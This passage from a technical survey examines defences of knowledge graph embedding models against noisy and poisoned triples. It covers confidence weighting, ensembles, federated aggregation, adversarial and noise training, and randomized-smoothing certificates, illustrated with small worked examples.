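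Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) found a much smaller gain from CKRL in *Towards Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*. They gave each entity a vector of 100 numbers, where Xie and colleagues had used 50. At 40% noise, Hits@10 was 55.7% for TransE and 56.6% for CKRL, a gain of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 in the earlier results. The gain shrank almost entirely because plain TransE did better, so much of CKRL's original advantage may have come from a weak baseline.

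### Learned filters

CKRL adjusts its weights by a fixed rule, and later researchers trained a second model to set them. NoiGAN, as Sharma and colleagues describe it, uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. A generator produces false triples, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from high-confidence training triples. The discriminator's output becomes the new confidence score. NoiGAN worked best when it rounded the scores to 0 or 1, which amounts to keeping or dropping each triple. Since the discriminator learns from generated errors, it may miss planted triples that don't resemble them.

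Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues also made yes-or-no decisions, using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. Each relation has its own agent, which goes through that relation's triples and decides which to keep. The KGE model trains on these, and the agent receives a reward:

average plausibility score of the kept triples + α · share of triples kept

The second term is there because the agents kept only a few high-scoring triples without it. Agents for similar relations share some parameters, so what one learns about birthplaces can help another with places of death.

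The table shows the MRR on FB15k-237 after the researchers added false triples of the same kind as in the CKRL study.

| Defence | TransE, 10% noise | TransE, 40% noise | RotatE, 10% noise | RotatE, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.221 | 0.192 | 0.301 | 0.273 |
| Remove the lowest scores | 0.224 | 0.195 | 0.303 | 0.278 |
| CKRL | 0.227 | 0.195 | – | – |
| NoiGAN | 0.228 | 0.199 | 0.308 | 0.289 |
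| Separate agents | 0.229 | 0.206 | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| Agents that share parameters | 0.231 | 0.226 | 0.318 | 0.302 |

At 40% noise, CKRL did no better than removing the triples with the lowest scores and retraining. The agents that share parameters did best. With them, RotatE did as well at 40% noise as it did at 10% without a defense. On WN18RR, however, separate agents worked better, probably because its 11 relations have little in common.

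The choice of KGE model made a bigger difference than any of the defences. Undefended RotatE at 40% noise scored higher than every version of TransE at 10%. A defender still using TransE would gain more here by switching models than by adding a filter.

*Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising* (2025) describes a newer filter that treats a triple as an error if the rest of the graph cannot reproduce it. Using entity types, the filter learns to compress the graph to a small set of essential triples and rebuild the rest from them. It labels triples that score below 0.5 in the rebuilt graph as noise. A planted triple that follows the graph's usual patterns could pass this test.

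### Ensembles

Another approach trains several models on different parts of the graph and averages them, so that no model sees every false triple. *Adaptive knowledge subgraph ensemble for robust and trustworthy knowledge graph completion* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2019) presents a version called AKSE. It picks each part by a random walk that steps between triples with the same head or the same tail and occasionally jumps to a new starting point. It then averages the models' vectors, giving a model more weight for a relation if its predictions on triples outside its own part differ less from the ensemble's.

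AKSE averages several models to reduce variance. The expected squared error of one model is the sum of its variance, its squared bias and the noise in the labels. Averaging K models with uncorrelated errors divides the variance by K and leaves the other two terms unchanged. False triples increase the variance, so an ensemble should be less affected by them. AKSE outperformed single models both on graphs with added errors and on NELL, a demanding test because an estimated 26% of its roughly 2.4 million triples are wrong.

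Averaging does little against a planted triple for the same reason. Suppose each part of the graph has an even chance of including the true birthplace, Lyon, and an even chance of including the false one, Kyoto. Models with only Lyon put Ana at (0, 0), those with only Kyoto put her at (8, 0), and those with both put her at (4, 0). The average is (4, 0), the same as for a single model trained on everything. The planted triple adds bias, and averaging more models does not reduce it. AKSE's random walk could make this worse, because planted facts about the same entity are neighbours and tend to end up in the same part. Ensembles that take a vote can do better, and some have proofs of robustness.

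*Parameter Averaging in Link Prediction* (2025) describes an alternative to ensembles that takes less computation. It averages snapshots of one model from a single training run. This improved general accuracy more than several ensembles did, but it is unlikely to stop poisoning, since all the snapshots come from training on the same poisoned graph.

### False triples that support each other

Most of these methods calculate a triple's confidence from the same graph that the attacker can edit. Random errors rarely agree with one another, so surrounding true facts can outweigh them, but an attacker can plant several false facts that agree.

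For example, suppose the attacker plants both (Ana, born_in, Turin) and (Ana, citizen_of, Italy) in the invented graph. Ana now has two birthplaces, so half of the resource flows through Turin to Italy. The path from a person to a birthplace to its country connects four pairs of entities, three of which also have a citizenship triple. CKRL's path confidence for the false citizenship is therefore about 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.38.

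The false birthplace scores even higher. CKRL also follows relations backwards, so it finds a path from Ana to Italy and then back to Turin. Italy has no other city in this graph, so all of the resource reaches Turin and the path confidence is 1. Lyon, the true birthplace, has no supporting path and gets 0. In a real graph, Italy would have thousands of cities, and each would receive almost none of the resource through the backward path, but the forward path from birthplace to country would still support the false citizenship.

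Path confidence has only a small weight in CKRL's total, but attackers can also manipulate local confidence. It is higher for triples that fit the vectors well, and Xi and colleagues chose ROAR's planted facts for how well they fit. The reinforcement-learning filter has a similar problem, because a planted triple with an above-average score raises the agent's reward. Deletion attacks are also a problem, because deleting one triple can remove the path that supported another true fact.

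Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters under targeted poisoning. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had developed CKRL, NoiGAN and the reinforcement-learning filter for errors already in a graph, but had not evaluated them on noise added as an attack. The attack in *MaSS* would be a natural test, since it plants the kind of path that CKRL counts as support. Researchers would need to report the weights of the planted triples as well as the rank of the attacker's chosen answer.

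### Evidence from outside the graph

A defender can avoid this circularity by basing the weights on evidence the attacker does not control. TransT, the method in *Embedding Learning with Triple Trustiness on Noisy Knowledge Graph*, uses entity types and written descriptions. According to Sharma and colleagues, it checks whether the types suit the relation, and whether the head's description vector plus the relation's vector points in roughly the same direction as the tail's description vector. AEKE compares the graph with entities' attributes. A person usually has a birth date and a place usually has a latitude, so AEKE can detect a triple that records a marriage between a person and a place.

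Types and attributes still cannot distinguish Kyoto from Lyon, but a description that mentions where Ana was born could, if it comes from a source the attacker could not write to. On Wikidata, the people who edit facts can also edit descriptions, and in an automatically built graph, the supporting text may be the fabricated paper that the false triple came from.

A source's reputation is another kind of outside evidence, and an operator can use it without judging the fact itself. The operator could give every triple from a new account or an unreviewed preprint a weight of at most 0.2 until a second, independent source confirms it. In the invented graph, suppose each planted fact pulls Ana towards (4, 0) and her true birthplace keeps a weight of 1. The attacker then needs six planted facts at a weight of 0.2 to put Italy ahead of France, instead of two at full weight, however well the planted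 facts support each other.

This would also help with the review backlog, because the operator could train on unchecked edits at a low weight. However, true facts from new sources would also count for less, which matters most for rare entities with no other facts. An attacker with an established account would avoid the low weight.

### Training with several owners

Hospitals or companies that cannot share their graphs can still train a KGE model together through federated training. Each participant, called a client, trains on its own graph and sends vectors to a server. In FedE, a common method, the server averages each entity's vectors across the clients that have it and sends the result back. The problem is the same as before, except that some clients, rather than some triples, are unreliable.

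In *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024), Zhou, Guo and colleagues showed that one client can make another client's model predict chosen false facts without access to the victim's graph. The attacker first infers which relations the victim's graph contains, then trains a separate model on poisoned triples and sends the server gradually adjusted updates. The attack succeeded every time on TransE with WN18RR, and the model's ordinary performance hardly changed.

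Plain averaging does not protect against malicious clients. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) notes that a single one can corrupt the shared model. Suppose two honest clients put Ana at (0, 0) and a malicious third client sends (12, 0). If the server averages the three positions, Ana moves to (4, 0). If it takes the median of each coordinate instead, Ana stays at (0, 0).

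*Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) explains that the median works as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. In a knowledge graph, this condition has to hold for each entity separately. If only one honest client has facts about Ana, the median of its value and the attacker's is their average, so the attacker can reach (4, 0) by sending (8, 0). Rare entities are therefore the hardest to protect with this method too.

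The evidence on other forms of robust aggregation comes mainly from related systems, and it is mixed:

- **Limiting the size of updates.** *Entente* (2025) tested this in a system that detects network intrusions, with one malicious client among three or four. Without the limit, the attack succeeded much more often or training could not finish. A limit may do less against the attack by Zhou and colleagues, which already works gradually.
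- **Choosing clients by similarity.** *Rethinking One-Shot Federated Graph Learning* (2026) found that this gave no robust defence against three clients with flipped labels. Honest clients with fragmentary graphs also looked unusual, so distance was a poor sign of malice. Pulling contributions based on little data towards the other clients' consensus worked better, though a client with a large graph would escape this.
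- **Testing each client's update on held-out data.** The survey describes methods that base a client's weight on such tests. They would probably miss an attack that changes a few chosen answers and leaves overall accuracy almost intact.

The server also has less outside evidence than the owner of a single graph. It may know which hospital sent an update, but it cannot see the triples used to compute it or check them against a second source.

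## Adversarial training and training with noise

Adversarial training, unlike weighting triples, does not require the defender to judge which triples to doubt. The defender repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts it until the attack stops working. This is a standard defence for image classifiers, but it is hard to apply to poisoned triples, and much of the knowledge graph work called adversarial training has a different purpose.

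### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest loss L on the training examples x. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest loss after an attacker has changed each example for the worse:

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change and ε limits its size. Training alternates between an inner step, which holds θ fixed and searches for the δ that raises the loss most, and an outer step, which holds δ fixed and updates θ to lower the loss.

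The inner search is usually approximate. The quickest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

The sign function turns every entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so each coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger attacks take several smaller steps, recompute the gradient at each step, and bring the total change back within ε whenever it exceeds that limit.

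### One gradient-sign step on TransE

In the invented graph, Ben is at (4, 0) and citizen_of is (1, 2), so the query (Ben, citizen_of, ?) points to (5, 2), which is exactly where Italy is. The nearest wrong answer is Turin, at (4, 1). With squared distances and a margin of 1, the expression inside the margin loss is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, so the loss is zero and ordinary training makes no update from this pair.

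An attacker may now shift each coordinate of Ben's vector by up to 0.6. The loss is flat here, so the attacker uses the gradient of the expression inside it, which is (−2, −2) with respect to Ben's vector. A step of 0.6 per coordinate in the direction of the signs, (−1, −1), moves Ben to (3.4, −0.6). The query is now at (4.4, 1.4), which is 0.57 from Turin and 0.85 from Italy, so the model predicts Turin. The loss has risen to 1 + 0.72 − 0.32 = 1.4.

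The outer step then updates the vectors to reduce this new loss. If Ben's unshifted vector continues to fit Italy exactly and Turin moves straight away from Italy, ordinary training has to separate Turin and Italy by only 1 unit, but adversarial training has to separate them by about 2.2, which in effect widens the margin. Turin also appears in two other triples, so training has to adjust several vectors to achieve this separation.

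The direction of the shift matters more than its length. The attacker moved Ben by 0.85 units in total. A shift of that length in a random direction would put Turin ahead of Italy less than one time in five, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions it would almost never do so. A model can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail against a small change in a direction chosen by an attacker.

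### Vectors, queries and triples

Anyone can submit an altered picture to an image classifier, but a KGE model's user submits only names, such as Ben and citizen_of, and the model looks up their vectors. Those vectors are part of θ, so shifting them is an attack on the model's parameters. The same is true of network embedding, which learns one vector for each node of an ordinary graph. *Adversarial Training Methods for Network Embedding* (2019) generated worst-case noise for these vectors before each batch of training. *Understanding and Improvement of Adversarial Training for Network Embedding* (2021) points out that researchers understand adversarial training on parameters much less well than the usual practice of perturbing inputs.

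Graph neural networks do take node features as inputs, so adversarial training suits them better. Even with these networks, researchers have largely limited it to specific datasets and types of network, according to *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025).

For systems that answer compound questions, the inner step of adversarial training can change the question. The attacker chooses which evidence to add from a finite list, so the change cannot be made arbitrarily small. However, the model stays the same, so the defender can test each altered question immediately.

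Triples are the hardest case. An attacker cannot add a tenth of a triple, and replacing Lyon with Kyoto may change the meaning of a fact completely. For this reason, Memariani and colleagues argue, attacks designed for images do not carry over to knowledge graphs. The effect of an edit also appears only after retraining, so the inner step becomes

max over edits E, with at most k changes, of L(model trained on the graph after E)

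FB15k-237 allows about 50 billion triples. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average training run takes about six hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, retraining the model to test every possible single addition would take about 34 million years, and doing the same for every single deletion would take 186 years. Adversarial training would need to repeat the search many times.

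The outer step also fails, because it is supposed to update θ while the attack stays fixed, but here θ results from training on the attacked graph. The defender can only change the training procedure, such as its loss or weights. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the corresponding approach for provable defences, which treats training and a single prediction as one function and makes that function robust.

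A defender could replace the full search with a quick estimate. The cosine measure of Bhardwaj and colleagues takes a fraction of a second to pick deletions for 100 targets. In each training round, a program could choose some predictions at random and use the measure to leave out the triples they most depend on, so that the model learns to make those predictions from other facts. This could help against deletion where other facts exist, but would not help with an entity like Ana that has only one triple.

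Nobody seems to have published a method that runs the min-max loop over triples, or a test of an adversarially trained link prediction model on a poisoned graph. Sharma and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research on the adversarial robustness of KGE models was at an early stage and that most studies proposed attacks.

### Harder false examples are not a defence

Many papers on "adversarial training" for knowledge graphs are about generating false triples that are harder to distinguish from true ones, and involve no attacker. For example, a model can reject (New Orleans, located_in, Barack Obama) from the entity types alone, but rejecting (New Orleans, located_in, Florida) requires some geographic information.

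Cai and Wang (2017), in *KBGAN*, used a second model to find such examples. For each true triple, training proceeds as follows:

1. The program draws a set of random corrupted triples.
2. A generator, which is a DistMult or ComplEx model, turns its scores for them into probabilities and picks one.
3. The main model, such as TransE, updates its vectors using the true triple and the chosen false one.
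4. The generator receives a higher reward the more plausible the main model finds the chosen triple.

The two models have competing goals, which is why the method is called adversarial. Its purpose is better link prediction, and Cai and Wang report substantial improvements on three benchmarks. It has practical drawbacks, since *Efficient, Simple and Automated Negative Sampling for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2020) notes that both models need training in advance. The self-adversarial sampling of Sun and colleagues needs no second model. It gives corrupted triple i the weight

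exp(α · scoreᵢ) / sum over j of exp(α · scoreⱼ)

where a larger α concentrates the weight on the most plausible triples.

This weighting can help a poisoner. Suppose an attacker plants (Ana, citizen_of, Italy) in the invented graph, and the program corrupts it by replacing Italy with France, Lyon, Turin and Japan. With α = 1 and the old vectors, the four copies get weights of 78%, 19%, 3% and less than 0.1%, whereas equal weighting would give each 25%. France is the true answer, but it is missing from the graph, so training treats it as false. The first update pushes hardest against France because it is the most plausible of the four.

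*Diversified and Adaptive Negative Sampling on Knowledge Graphs* (2024) still uses "adversarial training" to mean the joint training of a generator and a discriminator. Unlike the other methods of this kind, NoiGAN, described earlier, uses the competition between the two to find false triples in the graph. With the others, a defender should not take a gain in accuracy as evidence of robustness to attack, because a planted triple still enters training as a true example.

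### Adversarial sets built from rules

Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, solved a real min-max problem, with logical rules in place of an attacker's goal. Suppose a rule states that every capital of a country is also a city in that country. A model breaks the rule if it scores "capital of" higher than "city in" for the same pair of entities. The inconsistency loss measures the size of the violation:

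max(0, score of the condition − score of the conclusion)

If the condition has several parts, its score is the lowest score among them. The inner step looks for the vectors that violate the rule most, and the outer step trains the model on the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the violation.

These vectors need not belong to any real entity. They only have to obey the same limits as the entity vectors, for example that every entry lies between 0 and 1. This lets the program climb the gradient instead of trying all pairs of entities, and for simple rules it can skip the search altogether. For a DistMult model, say that capital_of is (0.9, 0.2) and city_in is (0.5, 0.6). The gap between the two scores is

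0.4 · h₁t₁ − 0.4 · h₂t₂

The violation is largest, at 0.4, for an imaginary city and country that both have the vector (1, 0). In general, the largest violation is the sum of the positive differences when each entry of city_in is subtracted from the matching entry of capital_of. Training can remove it by making every entry of city_in at least as large as the matching entry of capital_of. In tests on small artificial graphs, using such formulas cut training time to about a fifth.

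The table shows the MRR on FB122, a part of Freebase about people, places and sports.

| Test triples | DistMult | DistMult with rules | ComplEx | ComplEx with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow from the rules | 0.874 | 0.948 | 0.887 | 0.984 |
| Do not follow from the rules | 0.313 | 0.330 | 0.329 | 0.338 |
| All | 0.628 | 0.675 | 0.641 | 0.698 |

Nearly all the improvement is on facts that the rules already imply. On WN18 with a fifth of the training data, the rules raised ComplEx's MRR from 0.356 to 0.366, and with half the data, they raised it by 0.002.

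Minervini and colleagues aimed to improve predictions and did not test poisoning, where rules could help or harm. For example, a model might enforce the rule that people are citizens of the country where they were born, and its graph might correctly record that Ana was born in Lyon and that Lyon is in France. If an attacker plants (Ana, citizen_of, Italy), the rule keeps the score of (Ana, citizen_of, France) at least as high as that of the lower-scoring of those two facts. If the attacker plants (Ana, born_in, Turin) instead, the rule raises the score of (Ana, citizen_of, Italy). Strictly enforcing rules would therefore protect against crude attacks that plant false conclusions, but would strengthen attacks that plant false premises, such as *MaSS*.

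### Training on misleading questions

Xi and colleagues came closest to adversarial training against a realistic attacker. They wanted to protect their question-answering systems against the version of ROAR that combines planted facts with misleading evidence, which they called bait. They ran the attack on every training question to produce a misleading version, paired that version with the original question's true answer, and added the pair to the training data.

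For example, the author of Brickerbot, malware that permanently disables devices, could make it flood networks with traffic as the malware Mirai does. The training pair would match a question that includes this extra symptom with a remedy that works for Brickerbot, instead of the password reset that works for Mirai. This would teach the system to rely less on the symptom.

Xi and colleagues separately varied the amount of bait in the attack and in the training questions. Training on questions with bait reduced the success of backdoor attacks, especially when the questions contained more bait than the attacker used. A defender would therefore have to guess the attacker's budget and exceed it. Even a small budget is dangerous, because in one backdoor test a single piece of bait, with no planted facts, raised the attack's success rate by 0.44.

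The defence was much less effective against what Xi and colleagues call targeted attacks. They define a backdoor attack as one that must produce a chosen wrong answer to every question containing a trigger, while a targeted attack only has to make the answers wrong. A backdoor attacker must move the question's vector towards one particular entity, which training can prevent, but a targeted attacker can move it in any direction away from the right answer, so training has far more directions to defend against.

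The training cannot work against planted facts alone, because without bait the misleading version of a question is the same as the original, so the extra pair adds nothing. The experiment also measured only how often the attack succeeded. A defender would need to know whether a system trained to discount unusual symptoms also discounts them when they are real.

### Adding noise to the vectors

Song and colleagues replaced the worst-case search with random noise. Their method, RKGE-D, is meant for models whose vectors shift after training. The Bio-Ontology Research Group's *New publication at ESWC 2026* lists possible causes of these shifts, including rounding the numbers to save memory, adding noise for privacy, updating the model and deliberate manipulation.

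During training, RKGE-D adds noise to each entity vector e:

noisy e = e + α · (Gaussian noise of size σ)

The defender chooses the noise scale α. The method computes σ from the vectors, as the value that 99.73% of their entries stay below in absolute value. This is necessary because one model's vectors may contain much larger numbers than another's, and a few extreme entries would distort simpler ways of rescaling.

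The model then has to work out how to undo the noise. RKGE-D uses an energy E, which is the plausibility score with its sign reversed, so plausible triples have low energy. The denoising loss is

‖n − n̂‖², with n̂ = −(gradient of E with respect to the noisy head)

where n̂ points in the direction in which the triple becomes plausible fastest, and n should be the shift back to the clean vector. The preprint describes n as the added noise, which has the opposite sign. Taken literally, that would train the model to treat the clean position as the least plausible one nearby. Training adds the denoising loss, multiplied by a weight λ, to the model's usual loss.

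Suppose the energy is half the squared distance in TransE and the noise moves Ben by (0.3, −0.4). The triple (Ben, citizen_of, Italy) now has an error of (0.3, −0.4), so n̂ is (−0.3, 0.4), which undoes the noise and gives a loss of zero. If the energy is the plain distance instead, the gradient always has length 1, so n̂ is (−0.6, 0.8) and the loss is 0.25. The denoising loss thus favours an energy that rises more and more steeply with distance from each true triple.

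The method relies on a result that Pascal Vincent published in 2011. When Gaussian noise is added to a set of points, the best estimate of the displacement from a noisy point back to its original is proportional to the gradient of the log density of the noisy points. Statisticians call this gradient the score (unrelated to plausibility scores) and call learning it score matching. A model that learns to remove noise therefore also learns where the data are concentrated, without calculating the density. In RKGE-D, the gradient of the energy serves as this score.

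### What the noise tests measured

The preprint tested RKGE-D on FB15k-237 by adding noise to the entity vectors and measuring link prediction performance. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for some of the models. TuckER scores a triple by combining the vectors for its two entities and its relation through a shared, learned tensor.

| Model | MRR at noise scale 2 | MRR at noise scale 5 |
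|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.262 | 0.133 |
| RotatE | 0.286 | 0.161 |
| DistMult | 0.282 | 0.189 |
| ComplEx | 0.281 | 0.161 |
| TuckER | 0.255 | 0.141 |
| TuckER with RKGE-D | 0.294 | 0.286 |

At scale 5, RKGE-D doubled TuckER's MRR, even though training used scales of at most 1. No undefended model tested at that scale scored above 0.194. At scale 2, the advantage was small. Undefended RotatE came within 0.008 of the defended TuckER's MRR, and undefended ComplEx, RotatE and DistMult all had a slightly higher Hits@10 than the defended TuckER.

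The researchers also applied RKGE-D to HousE, a model that represents relations with reflections and rotations. Smaller amounts of noise hardly affected HousE, so they used noise scales of 100 and 150. RKGE-D raised its MRR from 0.271 to 0.302 at scale 100 and from 0.210 to 0.263 at scale 150. These figures can't be used to compare HousE with the other models.

The noise scales are hard to interpret, but since σ is close to the largest entry in the vectors, noise at scale 2 should be larger than the vectors. Such noise can still leave rankings intact because a plausibility score adds up many coordinates, and independent errors partly cancel. The errors from a gradient-sign step do not cancel because they all push the loss in the same direction. Song and colleagues did not test such steps, so their results are better evidence of resistance to accidental errors, such as rounding, than of resistance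 to an attacker with access to the vectors.

The ranking results also lack a noise-free column, so they don't show how much accuracy each model lost to noise. The preprint reports only that RKGE-D improves results on clean vectors by about 0.4%. This suggests that the defence does little harm to accuracy, though too much noise in training or too high a weight on the denoising loss did reduce accuracy.

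Song and colleagues expected steadier vectors to help most with questions that take several steps, because errors build up with each step. On two-step questions, the MRR rose from 9.7% to 10.0% for PairRE and from 7.8% to 9.0% for Rot-Pro. The preprint's figure of 44.2% for ComplEx with RKGE-D must be a misprint, because only 8.0% of the correct answers ranked in the top ten.

One example in the preprint is a query for the time zone of Missouri's capital. Rot-Pro answered Central Time, and the version defended with RKGE-D answered Eastern Time, which is marked correct in the preprint. The capital, Jefferson City, is on Central Time, so the expected answer was wrong.

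The conference version, *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026), reports consistent improvements in accuracy and robustness across several kinds of KGE model. Both versions propose a way to certify how much noise a prediction can withstand.

### Why steadier vectors do not stop planted triples

The 2026 abstract lists noisy triples among the causes of shifted vectors. A planted triple does shift vectors, but during training, so the noise then surrounds the shifted position rather than the original one.

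In the invented graph, the false birthplace in Kyoto moves Ana's vector to (4, 0), where the model predicts Italy. Suppose noise later moves the vector to (4.3, −0.4). A model with perfect denoising returns it to (4, 0) and predicts Italy again, so the defence makes the attacker's result more stable.

Training with noise does not prevent the original shift either. If Ana is at horizontal position v, the loss from her two birthplaces is v² + (v − 8)², which is smallest at v = 4. Noise with mean zero and variance s² adds an average of s² to each term regardless of v, so the minimum stays at v = 4.

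Worst-case shifts give the same result. If an attacker can move Ana by up to ε separately for each triple, the sum for v between 0 and 8 is

(v + ε)² + (8 − v + ε)² = v² + (8 − v)² + 16ε + 2ε²

The last two terms do not depend on v, so the minimum is again at 4. Real models are more complicated, and noise might reduce their dependence on single triples. To test this, a researcher would have to poison the graph first, train with and without RKGE-D, and compare the ranks of the attacker's chosen answers.

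Results from Kapoor and colleagues also suggest that a model's resistance to changed triples is a poor predictor of its resistance to changed vectors. They changed a random share of the triples or vectors throughout training. On the small UMLS and KINSHIP graphs, accuracy began to fall when they changed 1% or 2% of the vectors, but most models showed a clear decline from changed triples only at 32%. On FB15k-237, two of the five models were instead more sensitive to changed triples, losing accuracy at 8% but tolerating changes to up to about 16% of the vectors. In some cases, changing a few triples at random even raised accuracy, probably because it reduced overfitting.

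## Proving that small changes to the vectors cannot change an answer

A certificate proves that no shift up to a stated size can change the answer, which a test with random noise cannot do. Song and colleagues took theirs from image classification, where Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) how large a shift the randomized smoothing method can withstand.

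### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's single answer with a vote. For the query (Ben, citizen_of, ?), it works as follows:

1. A program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in Ben's vector, and the model answers the query.
2. The program repeats this, say, 100 times and notes the most frequent answer.
3. It runs a larger, fresh batch of trials and counts how often the same answer comes up.
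4. From this count it computes a lower bound p on the answer's probability, at a chosen confidence such as 99.9%.
5. If p is above one half, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28, p = 0.9 gives a radius of 1.28σ. Shifting Ben's vector by less than that in any direction cannot change the majority answer.

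The radius also depends on the number of trials, because few trials give a loose bound. The table gives the radius for 1,000 trials at 99.9% confidence.

| Trials with the same answer | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | 0.50 | just above 0 |
| 900 | 0.87 | 1.11σ |
| 990 | 0.976 | 1.98σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ |

The last row shows the largest radius possible with 1,000 trials. If all n trials agree, the best lower bound at confidence 1 − α is α^(1/n), here 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.993. Even a model that never changed its answer under noise would get a radius of only 2.46σ. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 trials per image, which raises the maximum to about 3.8σ.

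### Why the bound holds

Suppose an attacker shifts Ben's vector by δ. The noisy copies now form a cloud around the new position, and this cloud overlaps the old one. The defender knows only that vectors giving the answer Italy make up at least a share p of the old cloud, and must work out how small their share of the new cloud could be.

Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst case is a straight boundary at right angles to the shift, with Italy on the side the attacker is moving away from. For Italy to have a share p of the old cloud, this boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from its centre. After the shift, Italy's share is

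Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

and it stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.9 and a shift of length σ, for example, Italy keeps at least Φ(0.28), or 61%, of the vote. The argument needs no knowledge of the model's formula. It also cannot be improved without such knowledge, because a model with exactly this straight boundary would change its answer just beyond the radius.

### The guarantee covers the vote, not a single run

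In the invented graph, Ben's query points to (5, 2), where Italy is. The nearest wrong answer is Turin, 1.41 units away. The model switches to Turin when the query crosses the midpoint between them, so the shortest shift that changes the answer is 0.71. With σ = 0.5, Italy gets about 92% of the vote and the certified radius is 0.70, just under that shortest shift.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes how the certified radius first grows with the noise level σ, then falls to zero once the noise is too large for the region that gives the answer. With σ = 2, Italy gets only 41.3% of Ben's vote, so the formula above cannot certify any shift.

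A fuller formula also uses the runner-up's probability:

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(probability of the top answer) − Φ⁻¹(probability of the runner-up))

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this can certify an answer with less than half of the vote. The model ranks Ben himself like any other entity, and in the example he is the runner-up, with 14.0% of the vote. The radius is then 0.86.

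That is longer than 0.71. If someone moves Ben's vector 0.8 units towards Turin, the vote still returns Italy, but the ordinary model, run once without noise, returns Turin. An operator who certifies the vote and then serves the ordinary model's answer may therefore have no guarantee for that answer.

Song and colleagues make this substitution in their 2025 preprint, arguing that the gap between the ordinary model and the smoothed one becomes negligible at high confidence. However, the confidence level concerns only the estimate of p. A model could answer Italy everywhere except in a thin band between 0.1σ and 0.2σ to one side of Ben. The band contains 4% of the noise, so the vote has a radius of about 1.75σ, yet a shift of 0.15σ changes the ordinary answer. More trials would measure the 4% more precisely but would not remove the band.

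The substitution is harmless for several KGE models. If only the query entity's vector changes, the boundaries between answers are flat in DistMult, ComplEx, TuckER, and TransE with Euclidean distance. If one of those boundaries were closer to the vector than σΦ⁻¹(p), noise would cross it with probability greater than 1 − p, which contradicts the bound on p. The simple radius is therefore valid for the ordinary answer too. This argument doesn't extend to models that pass the vectors through a neural network.

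### Exact radii without any trials

Straight boundaries also allow a defender to skip the noise. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, studied classifiers that assign each input to the nearest of several stored points, which is how TransE chooses a tail. For a query point q, correct tail t and wrong tail t′, the distance to the boundary is

(‖q − t′‖² − ‖q − t‖²) / (2‖t − t′‖)

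For Ben, Italy and Turin, this value is (2 − 0) / (2 × 1.41) = 0.71. The smallest value over all wrong tails is the exact radius, which the program can compute in one pass over the entities. For DistMult, the program similarly divides the difference between the two scores by the length of r ∘ (t − t′).

Many versions of TransE measure distance by adding up the absolute differences in each coordinate instead of using straight-line distance. For classifiers that measure distance this way, Voráček and Hein proved that finding the shortest straight-line shift across a boundary is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Smoothing still works for these classifiers, as it does for neural networks.

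### Certified results for RKGE-D

Song and colleagues applied smoothing to link prediction by treating each test query as a yes-or-no question about whether the correct entity ranks first. They ran 1,000 noisy trials per test triple at 99.9% confidence and reported two measures. Certified accuracy is the share of test triples with a radius above zero, which requires the correct entity to rank first in at least 550 trials. The average certified radius is the mean radius over all test triples, which they divided by σ to make the models comparable.

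The table gives most of their results on FB15k-237. ConvE and HConvRot are neural networks, and "-D" marks models trained with RKGE-D. The last column is the average radius divided by the certified accuracy. If uncertified triples count as zero in the average radius, this is the average radius over certified triples alone.

| Model | Certified accuracy | Average radius / σ | Average over certified triples |
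|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 0.156 | 0.229 | 1.47 |
| HConvRot | 0.166 | 0.219 | 1.32 |
| TransE | 0.194 | 0.321 | 1.65 |
| RotatE | 0.203 | 0.333 | 1.64 |
| DistMult | 0.208 | 0.396 | 1.90 |
| ComplEx | 0.210 | 0.367 | 1.75 |
| TuckER | 0.253 | 0.520 | 2.06 |
| TuckER-D | 0.253 | 0.526 | 2.08 |
| HousE | 0.263 | 0.572 | 2.17 |
| HousE-D | 0.266 | 0.578 | 2.17 |

Even the best model has a certificate for only about a quarter of the test triples. The choice of model affects certified accuracy far more than the defence does. Switching from TransE to undefended TuckER raises it by 0.059, while adding RKGE-D raises it by 0.003 for HousE and not at all for TuckER.

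This is surprising, because RKGE-D doubled TuckER's MRR under heavy noise. It also raised the share of correct answers in first place from 9.2% to 19.8% at noise scale 5, so the main explanation cannot be that certified accuracy counts only first places and ignores improvements such as a correct answer rising from tenth to second.

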